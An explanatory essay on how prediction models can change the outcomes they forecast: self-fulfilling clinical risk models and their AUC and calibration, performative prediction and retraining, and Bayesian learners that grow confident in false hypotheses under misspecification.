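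Under these assumptions, only one group's treatment changes, and withdrawing treatment harms that group if it was helping them. If the treatment improves survival in both groups, treating only those with the better prognosis can't lower the model's AUC. A hospital that switches from treating everyone to reserving such a treatment for patients with the better prognosis will therefore always harm patients, and the AUC will never fall. This holds however accurate the model was on past data. In simulations, the researchers found harmful self-fulfilling models even without extreme treatment effects or strong differences between the groups in how well the treatment worked. The AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

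A model can also appear to get worse because it is helping patients. Suppose that without a preventive drug, 40% of one group and 10% of an equally large group have heart attacks. Doctors use a model to find the high-risk group and give it the drug, which cuts that group's rate to 15%. The overall rate halves, from 25% to 12.5%, but the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56 because the two groups' rates are now closer together. If a hospital withdrew the model because of its lower AUC, the high-risk group would no longer get the drug and the overall rate would return to 25%.

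What a change in AUC means therefore depends on the old policy and on whom the doctors now treat:

| New policy | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

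Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how an accurate forecast can lead to harm. A hospital reserves palliative radiotherapy for the end-stage cancer patients it expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they would not be treated, even though they would benefit most because their tumours respond better to radiation. Doctors do use prognosis in this way for small-cell lung cancer, where tools such as the Manchester score are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

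### What calibration reveals

Calibration is a better warning sign than the AUC. A second theorem in the paper covers a model that was calibrated on the old data and that doctors now use to decide whom to treat. The model remains calibrated if and only if, for every kind of patient, the treatment either has not changed or has no effect.

If the model was calibrated before it was introduced, its prediction *f*(*x*) for patients of type *x* equals their survival under the old treatment policy. If it is still calibrated afterwards, *f*(*x*) also equals their survival under the new policy. Survival is then the same under both policies, so introducing the model has not changed it. A model brought in to improve treatment should therefore lose its calibration if it succeeds, even though hospitals normally take stable calibration as a good sign.

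The direction of the error can also show whether patients were harmed or helped. In the survival example, the model predicts that 40% of the second group will survive and 20% do, so the gap is the harm. In the heart attack example, it predicts that 40% will have a heart attack and 15% do, so the gap is the benefit. The gap can be read this way only if nothing else has changed, and with EuroSCORE, surgical care had probably improved for other reasons. The theorem also assumes only two kinds of patient. A real model gives the same forecast to many different people, so gains for some could cancel losses for others and leave the calibration intact.

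Developers often respond to poor calibration by retraining the model on recent records, but here the poor calibration was a warning, and retraining would remove it. The retrained model would predict 70% and 20%, would be perfectly calibrated, and would give doctors an even stronger reason not to treat the second group. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe the same problem with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their hypothetical case, a model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital offers ECMO only above 10%. Such patients die without the machine, so the next version of the model predicts 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer offers them ECMO.

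### Treatment in the training data

Most sets of medical records include both treated and untreated patients. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) examines three common ways of handling this mixture, each of which can mislead a doctor choosing a treatment.

Some developers include the treatment as an input. PREDICT, a model based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease and takes account of whether a person uses blood pressure medication. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, it gives a risk of 15%. If her doctor changes only the medication entry to "no", the estimate falls to 11%. This is probably because people on the medication had worse health to begin with, including earlier diagnoses of high blood pressure that the model leaves out. It would be a serious mistake to conclude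 that she should stop taking the medication.

The same misreading nearly affected public policy. A model fitted to the records of more than 17 million British adults predicted a lower risk of dying from COVID-19 for smokers than for non-smokers. It also included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes, as variables, so it probably attributed part of the harm of smoking to those diseases. Its developers had warned against drawing causal conclusions from it, but policymakers at first took it to mean that smoking protected people, and France nearly left smokers out of its shielding policies.

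Other developers use only the records of people who received the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models that predict outcomes after ECMO. All 58 included only patients who had received ECMO, though the stated main purpose of 11 was to inform decisions about whether to start it. Doctors had already judged these patients suitable for ECMO, and other patients may do worse on it in ways the models can't detect.

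The remaining approach ignores treatment altogether and estimates each patient's risk under whatever care similar patients received. British doctors use one such model, QRISK3, to help decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. Some people in its training data started statins during the ten-year prediction period. A patient may therefore have a low predicted risk because similar people later took the drug, just as the pneumonia patients with asthma appeared safe because they had received intensive care.

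Van Geloven and colleagues recommend *prediction under interventions*, in which a model estimates a patient's risk both with and without the treatment. To build one, developers need either trial data or records of everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Van Amsterdam co-wrote this article and the one on intensive care, so the three medical papers are not fully independent, but readers can check the proofs and examples themselves.

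### Knowing who will fail and what would help

A forecast may be of little help even to someone who knows the effect of every available action. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) examines what a decision maker should measure about each person before acting, assuming she knows exactly how the causes produce the outcome.

One of their examples is a college official who wants students to return for a second year. In a simple version, a student returns only if she has enough time to study and knows enough mathematics. A quarter of students lack the time, a quarter lack the mathematics, and the two problems are independent. Of every 16 students, 9 have neither problem, 3 lack only time, 3 lack only mathematics and 1 lacks both. The official can give any student financial aid, which frees her from paid work, or tutoring, but not both. Either costs 0.3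 of the value of keeping one student. These figures follow from the formulas in the paper:

| What the official knows about each student | Wrong predictions per 16 students | Students tutored | Students kept as a result | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether she will leave | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Whether she passed a mathematics test | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Whether mathematics is her only problem | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2.1 |

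A perfect forecast identifies all seven students who would leave, but not which kind of help each one needs. If the official tutors all seven, her effort is wasted on four of them. The mathematics test is a worse predictor than the forecast but is worth twice as much. The forecast would be worth the same if she offered aid instead of tutoring, since the problems that aid and tutoring address are equally common.

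Liu, Barocas and colleagues consider cases where every variable is yes-or-no. They prove that knowing the outcome in advance is the best single piece of information at every cost of action only if the same action would secure a good outcome for everyone. Otherwise, some other measurement is better for at least some costs. In most cases, this remains true when the decision maker can combine the forecast with other measurements.

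The theorem lets the decision maker choose any measurement, including ones that may not exist. For example, there may be no test that directly shows that mathematics is a student's only problem. The comparison with an ordinary mathematics test is more persuasive, because colleges already have such tests. The researchers acknowledge that few studies have checked whether predictions improve outcomes in practice. They also acknowledge that it is difficult to work out the causes, which their model takes as given.

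### When a forecast is enough

Many decisions need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella already knows that it will keep her dry and won't affect the rain. In the notation above, P(rain | do(umbrella)) = P(rain), so she needs only the probability of rain. A hospital that brings in extra nurses for a predicted flu peak is in much the same position. Balcarcel and colleagues accept that a model used only to estimate risk may not need causal methods.

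A forecast can also be enough to guide treatment when trials have already measured the treatment's effect. Suppose trials show that a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks at every level of risk. The drug then lowers a 20% risk by 5 percentage points and a 4% risk by 1 point, so doctors who use the model to treat the patients at highest risk are also treating those who benefit most. Van Amsterdam and colleagues themselves expect cholesterol-lowering drugs to help high-risk patients more.

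This argument applies to much of preventive medicine, but it depends on two conditions. First, the drug's proportional effect must be similar for different patients. That condition failed in the survival example, where both groups gained 20 points and prognosis didn't predict benefit, and in the radiotherapy example, where prognosis was misleading. Second, the model must estimate the risk without the drug, and QRISK3 estimates something slightly different. Van Geloven and colleagues add that an estimate of risk without treatment is sometimes all a doctor needs. If that risk is very low, the patient has little to gain from treatment, however well it works.

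Outside experts questioned how widely the 2025 paper applies. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics at Edinburgh, said that Britain's National Health Service did not yet use such outcome models widely. He thought the problem was less serious for diagnostic tools, because doctors usually follow a diagnosis with established treatment and the main errors are missed cases and false alarms. Peter Bannister of the Institution of Engineering and Technology said that more complex situations still needed study. Both agreed with the paper's central argument that accuracy alone is a poor basis for judging these models.

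The reservations are fair, because the paper contains proofs and simulations but no records of patients harmed by a model. It shows that such harm is possible and that a good AUC can't rule it out, but not how common it is. Hospitals also seldom move from treating everyone to treating one of two groups. The danger seems greatest where a hospital rations scarce care by prognosis. Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery at Edinburgh, gave the example of intensive rehabilitation after knee replacement. If a hospital reserves it for the patients with the best predicted recovery, the others get less physiotherapy and recover slowly, which seems to confirm the prediction. To find out whether the others would have gained more from the extra sessions, the hospital would have to give them to some of these patients, preferably in a randomised trial.

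## Can a forecast stay accurate when people respond to it?

A hospital's survival forecast affects patients only if doctors act on it, but some forecasts change the outcome because the public hears them. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made accurate economic forecasting impossible. For example, if an authoritative forecast of a recession led people to spend less, the economy would no longer be the one the forecaster had studied. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), Morgenstern thought this problem affected all predictions about society, but not predictions of natural events.

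A public forecast can make the outcome it predicts more or less likely. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1948 about the "self-fulfilling prophecy", a prediction that brings about the event it predicts. If people hear that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. A self-negating prediction prevents the outcome it predicts. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

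### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In 1954, two papers answered Morgenstern with the same mathematical argument. Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices. Suppose announcing a probability *p* makes the true probability *g*(*p*). The announcement is correct if *g*(*p*) = *p*. At least one correct announcement must exist if *g* is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the announcement never makes the true probability jump.

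This follows from the gap *g*(*p*) − *p*. The gap can't be negative when *p* is 0 or positive when *p* is 1, because *g*(*p*) is a probability and must lie between 0 and 1. Since the gap changes continuously with *p*, it must be zero for at least one value of *p* from 0 to 1.

Suppose a candidate's supporters are more likely to vote if they think she can win, so that

*g*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*

Setting *g*(*p*) equal to *p* gives 0.4*p* = 0.2, so *p* = 0.5. Her chance is 50% if a forecaster announces 50%, but 32% if the forecaster announces 20%.

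The forecaster has to know *g* to find the correct forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this requires knowing how much people will believe the announcement. If voters gave it only half as much weight, *g*(*p*) would be 0.2 + 0.3*p*. The correct forecast would then be about 29%, and announcing 50% would produce a chance of 35%. So a correct forecast may exist that no one can find. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of a whole economy and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

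### Several accurate forecasts of one bank run

There can also be more than one correct forecast. Suppose an official announces a probability *p* that a bank will fail, and the true probability becomes

*g*(*p*) = 0.05 + 0.9 × *p*³ / (*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³)

This curve is S-shaped. A few worried depositors make little difference, but beyond a certain point everyone tries to withdraw their money before the others do.

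| Announced chance of failure | Resulting chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 88% |
| 95% | 95% |

Announcements of a 5%, 50% or 95% chance that the bank will fail would each be correct. The bank's finances are the same in each case, but announcing 5% will probably save it, while announcing 95% will probably destroy it. Those two forecasts are both calibrated and have the same expected Brier score, about 0.05, so the official can't choose between them on accuracy. The 50% forecast is fragile, because announcing 52% instead would raise the chance of failure to 55%.

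Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite "hermits". Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when no correct private one was possible beforehand. With enough hermits, a public forecast can be correct whenever a private one can. In Palacio-Vera's model, the forecaster doesn't need to know how much people believe the forecast, because people revise their expectations after each error.

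*Price as Focal Point* (2026) examines prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price is a public estimate of their probability. It argues that a price can affect an election only if it becomes common knowledge and stays so long enough to organise people's behaviour. A high price can then help the favourite, or hurt them by persuading their supporters that they needn't vote. Donors and journalists also respond to polls and debates, which makes the effect of the price alone hard to isolate.

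### When no definite forecast is right

The 1954 argument fails for someone who always does the opposite of what a forecaster announces. Suppose she goes to a party if the announced probability that she will go is below 50%, and otherwise stays at home. The true probability that she goes drops from 1 to 0 when the announced probability reaches 50%, so no announcement is correct. An observer who hears the announcement and keeps quiet can still predict her perfectly.

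*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses a response of this kind to show how retraining can fail. If the model's forecast is 0%, she goes. Retraining on that result changes the forecast to 100%, and she stays at home. With further retraining, the forecast alternates between 0% and 100% forever.

An ordinary decision rule can also make every possible forecast wrong, even when nobody is trying to defy it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses models that predict which patients will soon have to return to hospital, so that staff can prevent it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of a group would return without a follow-up call and 10% with one, and that the hospital calls everyone whose predicted risk is at least 20%. If the model predicts 30%, the hospital makes the calls and 10% return. A model retrained on that result predicts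 10%, so the calls stop and 30% return. No single figure can be right under this rule, so the hospital needs a prediction under interventions, which gives one risk with a call and another without.

A forecaster who must give one number can do somewhat better by varying it at random. Suppose the contrary partygoer hears 49% half the time and 51% the other half. She goes every time she hears 49% and never when she hears 51%. The average forecast is 50% and she goes half the time, so the forecasts look calibrated when rounded to the nearest 10%. But the Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

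Approximate calibration can still be useful when many people respond to the same forecast. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster consider players who repeatedly choose their best action given a public forecast that is calibrated in a similarly approximate sense. They prove that, over time, the frequencies of the players' actions approach a mixture of Nash equilibria, situations in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone.

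### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues extended the question from single announcements to models trained on data. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Write θ for a model's adjustable numbers, and *D*(θ) for the distribution of cases that results once the model is in use. The model's *performative risk* is its average error on those cases:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases *z* drawn from *D*(θ)

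Here ℓ is a measure of error, such as the squared error. In ordinary training, *D* is the same whichever model the developer chooses.

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower error on the data that results from deploying it. Retraining on that data then leaves the model unchanged. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's error on the data that would result from its own deployment.

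An example adapted from the 2020 paper shows the difference. A video service predicts how likely viewers are to watch each film. The films are of two equally common kinds. If the service predicted 50% for every film, viewers would watch 70% of the first kind and 30% of the second. The service displays films with higher predictions more prominently, so raising a prediction by 10 percentage points raises the true probability by 2 points.

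| Model | Predictions for the two kinds | Share watched | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before the predictions had any effect | 70%, 30% | 74%, 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75%, 25% | 75%, 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83%, 17% | 77%, 23% | 0.183 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated, but the optimal model has a better (lower) Brier score because its exaggerated forecasts make viewers' choices more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. On data produced under the stable model, the exaggeration would add about 0.007 to the Brier score, but its effect on viewers lowers the score by 0.011.

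A developer can check that a model is stable by retraining it and seeing whether it changes, but has no comparable way to check that it is optimal, because the data don't show how people would have responded to a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the data never contradict it, even when a better model exists.

### When retraining settles down

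If the video service keeps retraining its first model, the prediction for popular films goes from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, and approaches 75%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The error is strongly convex, with a constant γ. This means that it curves upwards at least as steeply as a certain parabola as θ moves away from its best value.
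- The error is smooth, with a constant β. A small change in the data then makes only a small change in how the error responds to θ.
- The sensitivity, ε, is less than γ/β. Sensitivity is the most that the data can move for each unit of change in θ.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For a single announced probability and squared error, γ equals β, so the last condition requires the slope of *g* to always be between −1 and 1. In the election example, the slope is 0.6. A forecaster who started at 20% and kept announcing the latest result would next announce 32%, 39% and 44%, gradually approaching 50%.

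Suppose instead that predicting a traffic jam with probability *p* makes the true probability 1 − *p*. A forecast of 50% would be correct, but a model that starts at 20% will alternate between 20% and 80%. The slope here is −1, just outside the permitted range. In the bank example the slope reaches 2.7, and repeated revision leads to 5% if the first forecast is below 50% and to 95% if it is above.

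The paper also shows that any stable model lies within 2*L*ε/γ of any optimal one, where *L* is the most that the error can change per unit of change in the data. A stable model is therefore nearly optimal when people respond only weakly to predictions. These results assume that people respond to each model as if it were the first, and that they finish responding before the next retraining. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that drivers may adjust to a navigation system within hours, while loan applicants may take years to work out how a bank's model treats them.

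### Accurate forecasts are always possible

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always learn to make accurate predictions, even if the true probability jumps. The proof covers forecasts that change the outcome but not the facts they are based on. For instance, a prediction that a student will drop out may bring extra teaching but can't alter past grades.

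"Accurate" has an exact meaning here. With *x* for the facts about a case and *y* for the outcome, the forecasts *p* must satisfy

|average of *c*(*x*, *p*) × (*y* − *p*)| ≤ a small tolerance

for every test *c* in a chosen collection. If the only test is *c* = 1, the average forecast must match the average outcome, which is what the 1954 papers asked for. This is a very weak requirement. A forecaster who alternately tells the contrary partygoer 0% and 100% meets it while being wrong every time. Other tests give weight only to certain cases, such as students with low grades and forecasts near 30%, and the forecasts must be right on average for those too. Perdomo calls forecasts that pass the whole collection *performatively multicalibrated*.

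The method treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Before each forecast, an algorithm checks the past errors of similar forecasts. If even the highest forecasts have been too low, it announces 100%, and if even the lowest have been too high, it announces 0%. Otherwise, it looks for a value in between where past errors cancel out. The opponent then can't keep pushing the errors in the same direction, and after *n* forecasts the average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. For each new prediction, the finished predictor randomly picks one of the rules the algorithm used earlier, which lets it handle jumps.

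Perdomo also proves that such forecasts can be as bad as possible by another measure, the Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose that announcing 50% or less makes the true probability one percentage point higher than the forecast, and announcing more than 50% makes it one point lower. Every forecast is then off by exactly one point. The only way to pass all continuous tests is to vary the forecast at random between 50% and a value just above it, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Announcing 0% every time would be wrong 1% of the time and would score 0.01.

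In the hospital example, accurate forecasts could be worse for patients than wrong ones. The model's forecasts are accurate in Perdomo's sense only if they stay close to 20%, just below the threshold for half the patients and at or above it for the rest. Half the patients then get a call, and 20% of all patients return to hospital. If the model wrongly predicted 30% for everyone, they would all get a call and only 10% would return. The wrong forecasts would even have a better Brier score, 0.13 compared with 0.16.

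A lower error doesn't guarantee a better outcome either. In Perdomo's example, a forecast of 100% has the same error as a forecast of 0%, although the first makes the event almost certain and the second almost prevents it. Developers can train a model to favour good outcomes as well as small errors, but they then have to decide which outcomes are good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect this to the power of large online platforms, which can steer many people towards whatever the platform's operator wants.

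### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Economists had already named related problems. One is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a student's success from the number of books in the child's home, a proxy for how much the family values knowledge. If parents learn that the model affects university admissions and buy books to raise their child's score, the number becomes a worse proxy. Performative prediction is broader than Goodhart's law because it also covers people who aren't trying to manipulate anything, such as drivers who crowd onto a recommended road.

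The Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas published in 1976, concerns governments that base policy on past economic patterns. In the standard example, unemployment used to be lower when inflation was higher, so a government might raise inflation to create jobs. But once firms and workers expect higher inflation, they allow for it when they set prices and wages, and the extra jobs disappear. The policy changes the expectations that the old pattern depended on. Economists responded by including expectations in their models, often assuming that people expect what the model predicts. That assumption requires the kind of fixed point Grunberg and Modigliani had studied.

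### Evidence from real forecasts

Researchers have measured these effects far less often than they have modelled them. Kehrenberg and colleagues found that most experiments combine real records, such as credit histories, with an invented rule for how people respond. To observe real responses, a bank would have to introduce many different models and record what its customers did after each, which would be slow, expensive and possibly unethical. The researchers know of nobody who has collected such data. Fybish and Susnjak, who reviewed 84 works, rely mostly on hypothetical cases, though they cite evidence that predictions used in resuscitation decisions affect whether patients survive.

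*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports a small experiment in which arbitrary predictions became more accurate. In it, 201 people played five rounds of a game based on Newcomb's paradox, in which the payoff depends on what a predictor has guessed the player will choose. After each round, they saw the AI's prediction and their own choice. The AI followed a fixed policy and learned nothing from the players, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the players changed. Their belief in the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58%, so growing trust doesn't explain the rise. Someone who saw only the scores might have wrongly concluded that the system was improving.

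The best-known case from finance is the Black–Scholes–Merton model, a formula for pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites a study by MacKenzie and Millo, who found that the model "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved. The model therefore fit market prices partly because it was popular. After the stock market crash of October 1987, option prices moved away from the formula again.

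Data from the people who use a forecast can be especially misleading. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers an app whose developers want to learn about all its potential users but have data only on existing ones. In the worst case, existing users behave as the app predicts while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate in the developers' data but is wrong for most people. The paper proves a trade-off between changing people's behaviour and learning from it.

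A control group would help separate a model's accuracy from its effect on outcomes. Mindful Modeler's *You Can Break A Predictive Model By Using It* recommends observing some people whom the predictions don't affect. A phone company that predicts which customers will leave could withhold special offers from a random few and see how many leave. Fybish and Susnjak point out that this is much harder to justify in medicine, where the control group would have to include high-risk patients who get no extra help.

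## Can a system detect that its own model is wrong?

Doctors could spot the asthma error in the pneumonia models because they knew more about the disease than the records showed. A system that has only the records needs another way to detect such errors. The uncertainty it reports usually covers only the choice between the possibilities in its model, so it may not become less sure of itself when the model is wrong. Model uncertainty, the doubt about whether any of those possibilities is right, has to come from another source.

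### Growing confidence in a false hypothesis

A learner who follows Bayes' rule gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it as data arrive. For two hypotheses, the rule is

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data under the first hypothesis / probability of the data under the second)

Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads with probability 0.4 or with probability 0.7. She starts with even odds. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.4 by 0.4/0.7, and each tail multiplies them by 0.6/0.3, so a head and a tail together multiply them by 8/7. If 200 tosses give the expected 100 heads, the odds in favour of 0.4 reach (8/7)¹⁰⁰, or about 630,000 to 1. Both hypotheses are false, yet the learner is almost certain of one, and more tosses will make her more certain.

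Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied this situation in general. When the truth is not among the hypotheses, belief gathers, under certain conditions, on whichever hypothesis is closest to it. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P is the true distribution and Q is a hypothesis, the divergence is

*D*(P‖Q) = Σ P(*y*) × ln[P(*y*)/Q(*y*)], over each outcome *y*

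The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to a hypothesis Q is zero if Q is the truth and positive otherwise. For a fair coin, the divergence is 0.020 for the hypothesis that the probability of heads is 0.4 and 0.087 for the hypothesis that it is 0.7. Each toss adds the difference, 0.067, on average to the logarithm of the odds favoring 0.4 over 0.7, so the odds grow exponentially with the number of tosses.

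A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a similar result for models with infinitely many adjustable quantities, such as those that estimate a whole curve. If the true curve is outside the range the model allows, probability still concentrates near the closest curve inside that range.

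Sometimes two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, as 0.4 and 0.6 are for a fair coin. In more than a third of 200-toss runs, the counts of heads and tails differ by at least 14. The learner then favours one hypothesis by odds of at least 290 to 1, though later tosses may lead it to favour the other. Berk's paper includes an example in which belief never settles. Acting on a wrong model adds a difficulty, because the learner's actions affect what it observes next. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) point out in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that the learner's actions may never settle either.

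Bervoets, Faure and Renou argue that even someone learning alone may sometimes benefit from departing from Bayes' rule. But the coin learner would first need a reason to suspect that both her hypotheses are wrong, and she can't get one from her odds.

### Checking the favourite against the data

The odds compare the two hypotheses with each other, but the learner can also compare the one she favours with the data. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.4, she should expect 80 heads in 200 tosses, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.4 × 0.6), or 6.9. She got 100, which is 2.9 standard deviations above 80. Such a coin would give 100 or more heads in only about one in 400 sets of 200 tosses, so she has good reason to look for another hypothesis.

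The check takes longer to give a warning than Bayes' rule takes to make her confident. These figures assume that exactly half the tosses are heads:

| Tosses | Odds in favour of 0.4 | Gap between the heads observed and expected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 to 1 | 0.9 standard deviations |
| 50 | 28 to 1 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 630,000 to 1 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 10²⁹ to 1 | 6.5 |

After 50 tosses, the learner is 97% sure of a false hypothesis, and the gap is still small enough to be due to chance. The gap grows only with the square root of the number of tosses.

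A check also detects only the kind of discrepancy it measures. Suppose a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails. A learner who believed it was an ordinary fair coin would count 100 heads in 200 tosses, as expected. Counting how often the result changed from one toss to the next would reveal her error, but she would have to think of doing so. She would find 199 changes where she expected about 100, a gap of 14 standard deviations.

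Some errors would pass every check of this kind. The pneumonia models matched the records, so their mistake would have shown up only after hospitals began sending home patients with asthma.

### Belot's argument

The coin learner went wrong by ruling out the truth at the start. A more cautious learner could give some probability to every possibility she can describe. Well-known theorems then imply that she should be certain of converging to the truth, meaning that she must give this a probability of 1. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, considers this a defect in the Bayesian account of rationality because it makes a kind of arrogance compulsory. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

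In one of Belot's examples, a learner sees a sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and has to decide whether it is the binary expansion of a rational number, which means that its digits eventually repeat. Suppose she is open-minded, so that whatever she has seen so far, some further digits would persuade her that the number is rational and others would persuade her that it isn't. Someone who knew how she reasons could keep her from ever settling on an answer by showing her repeating digits until she was 90% sure that the number was rational, then irregular digits until she was 90% sure that it wasn't, and so on forever.

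An open-minded learner has to give failure a probability of zero, even though she fails on a great many sequences. Mathematicians call a set of sequences nowhere dense if one can extend any opening string of digits so that no sequence in the set begins with the longer string. A meagre set is a combination of nowhere dense sets that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The sequences on which the learner succeeds form a meagre set, so in this sense failure is typical.

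Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reply that this notion of "typical" is self-defeating. In a topologically typical sequence, the running share of 1s swings forever between values near 0 and values near 1. Someone who based her probabilities on what is typical would have to be sure in advance that a coin's share of heads would swing like this, which is not modest. Cisewski and colleagues propose that modest people with rival opinions should let new facts resolve their disagreements.

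*Bayesian Humility* (2016) responds differently, by pointing out that the argument relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Bayesians who reject this rule can admit that they could fail. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015) keeps the rule but argues that most of the worry disappears for a large, finite number of observations instead of an infinite limit.

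These replies are fairly convincing as a defence of Bayesian reasoning, but they don't give the learner a way to discover that her assumptions are wrong. Her certainty of success comes from the probabilities she started with, and no one can assign a starting probability to a possibility they have never thought of.

### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they knew when their evidence equally supported another theory that nobody had yet thought of. Today's scientists may be in the same position. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

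*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recounts how Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the rate at which it conducts heat to calculate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. The true figure is about 4.5 billion years. His model left out the heat that radioactivity generates inside the Earth, because nobody then knew about radioactivity. Kelvin could have checked the arithmetic and repeated every measurement without discovering the omission.

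Bayesians sometimes add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", to leave room for such surprises. This works if the learner can specify what the catch-all predicts. Suppose the coin learner assigns 1% probability to "some other bias", spreads it evenly over every bias from 0 to 1, and divides the remaining 99% equally between 0.4 and 0.7. After 200 tosses with 100 heads, the probability of some other bias rises to about 10%. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the odds in its favour are more than 500,000 to 1.

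In that example, however, the learner has already thought of the right kind of alternative. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and nobody can calculate how likely Kelvin's measurements were under a catch-all hypothesis such as "the truth is something I have never imagined". A learner can guess that probability, but her guess then determines how quickly she abandons her favourite theory. The catch-all is still useful as a reminder to keep some probability in reserve, but she can't use it to work out how much to keep or what to look for.

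### When the argument behind an estimate may be wrong

A rough allowance for error can still make a large difference, especially when a model gives a very small probability. Let *X* be the event and *A* the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg start from a basic rule of probability:

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

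A risk report supplies only P(*X* given *A*). Suppose this is one in a billion, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and a 1% chance of the event if it is. Then

P(*X*) ≈ 0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the model's figure. Almost all of this comes from the second term, so an even smaller figure from the model would make no difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on global catastrophic risks. With a number that small, practically any doubt about the reasoning matters more than the number.

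Ord and colleagues separate three things that can fail. The theory may be wrong, as Kelvin's was. The model may leave out something that the theory covers, as happened in the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. Or someone may make a mistake in the calculation. The chance that the argument is sound is then

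P(*A*) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

Error rates in published research give some evidence of how often such failures occur. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. A 1% chance of a serious flaw is therefore a plausible assumption for a long argument.

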